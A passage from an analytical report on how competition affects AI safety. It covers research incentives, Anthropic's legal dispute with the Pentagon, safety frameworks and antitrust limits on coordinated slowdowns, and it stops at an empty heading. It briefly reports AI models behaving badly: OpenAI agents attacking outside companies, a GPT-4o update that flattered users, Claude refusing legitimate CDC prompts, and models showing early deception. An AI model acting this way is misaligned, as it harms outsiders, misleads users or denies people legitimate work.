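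The evidence about Microsoft is thin. Frimpong concluded from it that even a mature system is exposed to pressure to deploy quickly. That is plausible, but a system can be exposed to pressure without giving way to it.

Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents, without interviews or internal records. Such documents cannot show how often staff raised concerns, or how often and why managers changed their plans in response. They are also skewed, because resignations make the news but a quietly postponed launch may leave no public record. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and had well-documented controversies. The comparison included no similar company under less pressure, so it cannot establish that competition caused the problems. Gebru left Google in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots, so at least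 that dispute arose without such a race.

A much larger survey of documents has a similar weakness. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Almost none acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had judged it one of the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. As Saeri and colleagues noted, whether a company discloses a risk does not show whether it manages that risk. The sample also left out several leading developers because their shares were not publicly traded.

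### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Customers can push a company to drop its precautions, and a government has ways to apply pressure besides taking its business elsewhere. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

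That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

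On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the break became public. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

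Hegseth's threat to use other vendors would have been empty if they had all insisted on the same two limits. Staff at Google and OpenAI made this point in the letter discussed earlier, and some of them later supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic was in the position of the only cautious firm in the payoff tables, except that its customer could punish it as well as leave.

The government argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said the company had wanted officials to call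 it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, Thayer argued, leaves the military unsure whether the system will work when needed.

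Part of this argument has force even if nobody at Anthropic wished the military harm. Elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for how the armed forces behave. A model can also refuse a legitimate request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

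Michael's fear of deliberate interference found less support in court. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the law on supply-chain risks. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

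The appeals court in Washington, which had jurisdiction over the designation under the other law, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

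The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law before Lin refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The law before the appeals court also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor could become a supply-chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon thinks too restrictive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

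Judicial deference also mattered. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, records that the appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. The court thought that having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in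 three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other companies could reasonably conclude that refusing a powerful customer is expensive even when a court sides with the company. But the dispute also shows that a strong product gives a careful company some bargaining power, since officials kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model after the designation. The case concerned limits on how a customer may use AI, so it is less direct evidence about pressure to skip tests before a release.

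### Why research institutions hurry

Universities and non-profit institutes have no shareholders, but their researchers compete to publish first. The best evidence that this lowers quality comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who work out protein structures, a field where a public database records the timing and quality of each result. The most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and scientists finished that work faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among groups with less to gain from publishing first.

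The penalty for coming second is real but smaller than many scientists believe. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams whose rivals published first received about 21% fewer citations over five years. Scientists they surveyed expected a much larger loss, which may make them hurry more than they need to. Nobody has measured the effect as precisely in AI research, which lacks a database that would make this possible.

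AI researchers have reason to feel that their field is crowded. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them. Reviewers have an obvious reason to notice a paper with the best score on a well-known benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), but they may give less attention to a careful paper on how a model fails.

Rankings can also reward tactics that have little to do with quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good but chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will be about 20 points above the average through luck alone. A university that submits one model has no such advantage.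 Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, but this conflict of interest does not affect the statistical argument.

Short or uncertain grants add to this pressure, because researchers need results before their next application. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American computer science, by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress kept most of the money in the budget it passed in January 2026, but the proposal itself gave researchers a reason to look for other sponsors.

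AI companies are the obvious alternative, and universities already depend on them in several ways. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, although universities still led in highly cited research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Academics who study the most advanced models usually need a company's permission to look inside them, and their students may hope to work for that company.

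Funding can create a similar dependence even in research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT FutureTech, received funding for their study of 200 companies from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also reviewed the study's design. The study examined some of MIT FutureTech's other funders. The researchers disclosed all this and said that no funder influenced the results. Their findings were unflattering to large companies, so such funding does not always soften criticism, but it may still affect which questions researchers choose to ask.

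### Remedies for research institutions

Some reformers want governments to share one large AI laboratory, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. European states founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. Competition continued inside CERN, where two separate teams searched for the Higgs boson with the same accelerator and announced their results together in 2012. Each team checked the other, and neither could win by neglecting the accelerator they shared.

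Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have different aims. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered a joint project that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. European proposals focus more on catching up with American companies. In 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to pool Europe's AI research resources in a similar way to CERN. The Commission launched a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 with €107 million, which on its own is far too little to train and study frontier models.

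The main objection is that particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value, while AI has a great deal of both. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results available. An AI laboratory that published everything could spread dangerous capabilities, while one that kept secrets would need far more trust among its member states. A laboratory that built frontier models could also become another competitor. One devoted to safety research would avoid that danger, but Ho and colleagues noted that companies might refuse to share their models with it, and that the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work is most needed.

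Publication norms are easier to change. Since 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* has allowed scientists to submit a study up to six months after a rival publishes the same finding, which reduces the penalty for taking more care. Such a policy would help less in AI, where researchers post papers online before submitting them to a journal and the posting date determines who was first.

Another possible norm is to delay or withhold work that could be misused. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing smaller versions first and the full model after nine months. Two graduate students released their own version of the full model before OpenAI did. Such a norm therefore needs support from most of the groups able to do the work. Even with that support, outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

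Public computing would directly reduce universities' dependence on companies. The United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and models. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced AI chips, in July 2025. The main objection is that such projects are too small, as xAI was already running about 200,000 chips at one site that year. The American pilot also relied partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so researchers using it still depended partly on companies. Unless funders reserve some public computing for safety research, academics who need quick results may use it to compete on the same benchmarks as before.

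## The view that competition can raise safety standards

The staff, investors and customers who push a company to hurry can also push it to be careful. Staff may prefer a careful employer, and customers may leave a supplier whose product fails. If enough of them do, safety gives a company an advantage over its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and Anthropic has built its strategy on it.

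### How a race to the top would work

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety. That November, he explained how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that publishes its safety methods lets rivals adopt them without repeating the research. Its good practices attract talented staff, so other companies match those practices to compete for the same people. Its published, detailed risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei added that he did not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

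His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he wrote that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he said, those companies almost always take much more interest in that practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

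This is plausible in an industry that competes hard for staff, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much recruits care. That mistake would still raise standards, at least until the rivals noticed it.

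### What ordinary competition can do

A more general economic argument applies even where staff are not idealistic. Customers complain about unreliable products, and rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users found that it flattered them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o helped with harmful requests more readily than its own models did, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions.

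Liability and insurance can put a price on risk before anything goes wrong. If a company has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim, an insurer has to charge at least $1 million a year. If better testing halves that chance, and the insurer can verify this, the company could save $500,000 a year. This works only if insurers are willing to cover the risk. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies.

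*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training reduces such damage, so an agency that pays for it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors.

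Suppose, using invented figures, that two agencies sell similar services and each earns 100. Safety training would cost an agency 30 and reduce its cost per booking by a tenth. With the type of demand Tsoy assumed, and leaving out the supplier's fee, their profits could be:

| | B pays for training | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for training | 91, 91 | 106, 87 |
| A does not | 87, 106 | 100, 100 |

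Each agency earns more by paying for the training, whatever the other does, so both pay and end up with 91 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms' failure to cooperate makes their products safer. Tsoy found more generally that competition leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The supplier of the AI model may invest too little in safety. Its safety training benefits every agency, but it collects only part of the gain because it has to bargain over fees. If a safer model saves the agencies 100 and the supplier can recover half of that, it will not spend more than 50 on the improvement. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

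### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks offer a way to check whether good practice spreads between rivals. A framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that he developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with the non-profit METR, before he joined Anthropic, so it did not come from a competitor looking for an advantage.

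Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the frameworks that twelve developers have published. They first appeared on these dates:

| Date | Developer | Government summits |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Six weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Four days before the Seoul summit |
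| 17 June 2024 | Naver | |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | |
| 3–11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere | Paris summit, 10–11 February |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | |

Imitation may explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, although METR was promoting the idea and governments were taking an interest. For most of the others, a government request explains the timing better. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Only three of them already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The deadline was the Paris summit (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). Six companies published in the nine days up to the end of that summit, and pressure from customers would not explain that timing. When Meta's framework came out, a forum post, *Meta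 Frontier AI Framework*, correctly predicted that several more would follow within a week because of the deadline.

Imitation had more influence on the content of the frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul commitments drew on the three existing frameworks. Companies that followed the commitments were therefore indirectly copying their rivals. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

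Four more companies later joined the original sixteen in promising to publish a framework, though there was no penalty for breaking the promise. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Laws came too late to be the main reason companies adopted safety frameworks, although some companies may have expected them. Laws now help to keep the frameworks in place. California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. xAI issued a new version of its framework two days before that date, and Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework eleven days earlier. Williams and Freund noted that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the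 European Union. This history therefore supports, at most, the claim that a few leading developers tried out a practice and governments then spread it. Karnofsky says this was one of the original aims.

### Whether the frameworks became stronger

If developers were competing to have the highest standards, we would expect their commitments to become stricter over time. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. About 75% of these changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one danger level partly as AI progress becoming about twice as fast, but a later version left out the number. Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026,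 dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, slightly fewer than half of all the changes were weakenings. A simple count also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Two other Claude models checked a sample and also classified most of the changes as weakenings.

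Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to loosen their own rules. When Meta and Google DeepMind later revised theirs, in April 2026, each strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but xAI's revision in June and Naver's in July weakened more than they strengthened. Law did not always raise standards either. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it cited its regulatory obligations and changed this to at least every twelve months.

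Zhu found that 64% of the significant changes were either missing from the company's own account of the revision or described too vaguely for a reader to identify. This was true of 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. If few people know what a company changed, tightening or loosening its commitments can have little effect on its reputation.

Weaker wording does not always mean less safety. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic kept its existing protections, began publishing regular risk reports and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and comparable in cost. Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that the old security targets might have drawn effort away from less glamorous work that was just as important.

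Karnofsky also thought that the original framework had led Anthropic to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. This work required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and the framework gave them a common goal. He was judging a policy he had helped to invent, but he was also open about its failures.

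### What buyers can and cannot reward

A market rewards safety when buyers bear the harm from a failure and can tell a safer product from a riskier one. A bank suffers if its chatbot leaks customers' data, and it can test competing models for this fault before choosing one. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make models accurate, keep data secure and prevent outputs that would embarrass a client.

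Safeguards against biological weapons meet neither condition. Most victims of an attack would never have bought the model, and customers cannot see the attacks that a safeguard prevents. Biologists do notice when a model refuses a legitimate question, so competition in this case penalises the more careful company. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported Amodei's remark that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

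A good safety record is weak evidence that a developer's risk of causing a rare disaster is low. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. After five years, the more dangerous developer would still have a 99.5% chance of a clean record, so buyers could hardly tell the two apart by their records.

Independent tests could help buyers compare developers, much as crash tests help people choose a car. But car buyers care about crash tests partly because their own safety is at stake. Someone who uses AI to write software has little personal reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist, even if the test results are reliable. A large customer such as a government might pay more, because it also has to protect the public.

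Another possible reply is that courts can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. This would help with ordinary accidents, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. The company's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it cannot ensure safety on its own.

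Buyers also have little influence over models that a company uses only internally. A developer may use such a model for months to write code and run experiments before customers see it, if they ever do. Buyers give developers little reason to slow down either, since customers who want a better model see a delay as worse service.

### Why Amodei now wants pacing as well

Amodei accepts that the race to the top also has a drawback. He wrote that a company has more influence on its rivals if it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, had criticised the company for making deals for $500 billion of computing power and for relying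 heavily on AI to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei described these as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing.

Amodei responds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money or part of its lead for safety. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but, as Constantin reported, did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners using them for defence. Amodei said that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead of several months by waiting.

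Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so encouraging others to copy them does not justify making everyone go faster. He also noted that Amodei concedes a company can raise others' standards without being first, though less strongly. Nobody has measured how much extra influence Anthropic gains from its lead, or how much that lead speeds up its rivals. This makes it hard to test Amodei's claim that the company reduces overall risk, which depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

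In September Amodei gave two reasons why competition on safety must now be combined with pacing. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies had convinced him that more capable systems with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so even the company that hoped to set the example had not solved the problem. Competition can spread existing precautions without giving researchers more time to develop new ones.

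Amodei did not think more time would have helped in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out complex plans, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show some of these dangers, and he now believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause gives rivals a chance to win Anthropic's customers, and it does not by itself stop Anthropic from developing stronger models internally. Amodei therefore also wants laws and agreements that would limit the pace of every frontier developer.

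## The view that agreements among leading firms are the greater danger

Limiting every developer's pace would require rivals to agree to stop competing on speed, and some critics fear such an agreement more than the race itself. A few companies acting together could withhold better products, keep smaller firms from catching up and make decisions that belong to elected governments. This view conflicts with the race models described earlier, in which fewer competitors often means less danger.

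### How a safety agreement could do harm

In the earlier example of two travel agencies, competition led both to pay for safety training that lowered their profits. If they agreed to skip it, both would earn more and their chatbots would be less safe. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of a similar agreement. It alleged that they had used a joint programme on pollution-control equipment to delay its introduction and avoid competing over it. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

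An agreement to slow AI down could be profitable even if nobody feared an accident. Suppose two developers would each spend $10 billion on a new model just to keep up with the other. If both skip it, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion, while the customers go without a better model. A company's willingness to slow down alongside its rivals is therefore weak evidence that it thinks the danger is serious, and a willingness to slow down alone is better evidence.

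A limit on how fast developers may improve their AI systems may also protect the leader. Suppose one developer scores 100 on some measure of capability and its challenger scores 80. If neither may improve by more than 5% a month, the leader can stay 25% ahead for as long as the limit lasts. A ceiling on capability would be fairer to the challenger, which could keep improving until it reached the ceiling. The leader might therefore prefer the monthly limit for reasons unrelated to safety.

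Common safety rules can burden small firms more than large ones. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $100 million. Legislators can allow for this, as California's frontier AI law does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Leading companies that make a private agreement have less reason than legislators to look after firms outside it.

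Smaller developers may also disagree about which risks matter. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, told the Guardian in October 2023 that doomsday scenarios were distracting people from harm AI could already do, such as spreading misinformation. A standard written by the largest developers would probably reflect their view of the risks more than his.

### The charge of regulatory capture

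Regulatory capture happens when companies influence their industry's rules so much that the rules serve them instead of the public. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws he thought were hurting start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had warned in 2024 that a hasty regulatory response to AI would entrench the largest technology companies.

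The administration made the same criticism in October 2026, after AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

Critics who want more regulation have also attacked the companies' plans. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere and that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. But he argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing practices it already has. He also expected Anthropic to revise the proposals if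 they hindered the company, and noted that Amodei's concern had not stopped it from preparing to go public.

Karpf's deeper objection was to letting an industry police itself. He pointed out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thought evaluators without such backing would end up like Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He wanted public enforcement instead, and cited former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

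Anthropic's interest in these rules is a reason to check who would pay for them, who could change them and whether a newcomer could comply. It does not show that the rules are bad, because a proposal can benefit its author and still be good policy. Sacks and Karpf have similar suspicions, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants rules that the companies do not control.

### What American antitrust law prohibits

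Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They approach a case in three steps:

1. **Is there an agreement?** A company that pauses on its own has agreed with nobody. Nor is it illegal for companies simply to watch and imitate each other. But an agreement need not be a written contract, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.
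2. **Do courts condemn this type of agreement outright?** They usually do if competitors fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Such agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good motives or good results.
3. **If not, does the agreement harm competition on balance?** Most cases reach this test, called the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that they could have got the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

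The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. States and private customers can sue, and customers who win damages receive three times their loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million subscribers each paid $240 for a year and an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions 5% less valuable. They would have lost $120 million that year, so the damages would be $360 million. A single member of the agreement could have to pay the whole sum.

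The companies' most obvious defence, that they slowed down for safety, would be weak under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided that competition benefits buyers, including through safer products. Defendants therefore could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

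An agreement to slow AI down because racing is dangerous would rest on much the same argument. The Court's reasoning fits AI badly in one respect, because it assumed that buyers can choose the quality and safety they want. As the previous section explained, buyers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. This difference is a good argument for Congress to change the law, but a judge may not be free to accept it.

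Companies could still argue that their agreement makes competition work better. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the more lenient rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because sports teams have to agree on some things to play each other. The Court still found that the limits broke antitrust law.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing information about threats carries the least risk to competition. A developer that warns its rivals how attackers got past its safeguards reveals technical details but little about its prices or plans. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that exchanging such information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) urged the government to take the same approach to AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose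 members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement on sharing information in March 2025. The risk would rise if a warning also revealed a release date or a customer's plans.

Joint testing is also likely to be lawful, although it can reveal more about a rival's products. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the models were already public. A company that tested a rival's unreleased model could learn what the rival was about to launch and how good it was. To reduce this risk, an outside evaluator could run the tests and report only the safety results.

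The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers further protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concluded that the act probably covers work such as designing tests together and exchanging technical benchmarks.

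Common safety standards need more care, because companies can use them to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust law, even though they had raised safety arguments. An AI standard would be easier to defend if smaller developers and independent scientists helped write it and companies remained free to sell products that did not meet it. An agreement to deny computing power to any developer that rejected the standard would look more like a boycott.

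An agreed limit on the speed of development is the most exposed of the four. Felstead examined a scheme for coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until there are adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop:

| Form of pause | Why developers stop | Legal risk |
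|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Considerable, but independent tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying with it |

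Separate contracts with an auditor do not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A continuing limit on the whole industry's progress would probably be harder to defend than any of these pauses, since it would apply even when no model had failed a test. Courts sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, so they might judge the companies' agreement under the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*.

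OpenAI's charter raises the same issue by promising that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead pointed out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but would presumably need that consent to help. The two competitors would then have an agreement to produce less.

Rivals have much more freedom to ask the government for a limit than to agree on one themselves. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together from antitrust liability, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to seek legislation instead of a private deal. Legislation would give elected officials the final decision, but it would not remove the concern about regulatory capture.

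### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows a defence even for serious restrictions. Companies must show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. American courts allow no such defence for agreements that they condemn outright.

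This defence would suit joint research better than a slowdown. Companies that agreed to go slower would have to explain how that promotes progress, and most of the benefit might go to the public rather than their customers. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, focused on EU law and found significant potential conflicts between AI cooperation and competition law.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. Similarly, AI developers could share a safety test but would risk breaking competition law by agreeing not to do more than pass it.

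### Buist v. Anthropic

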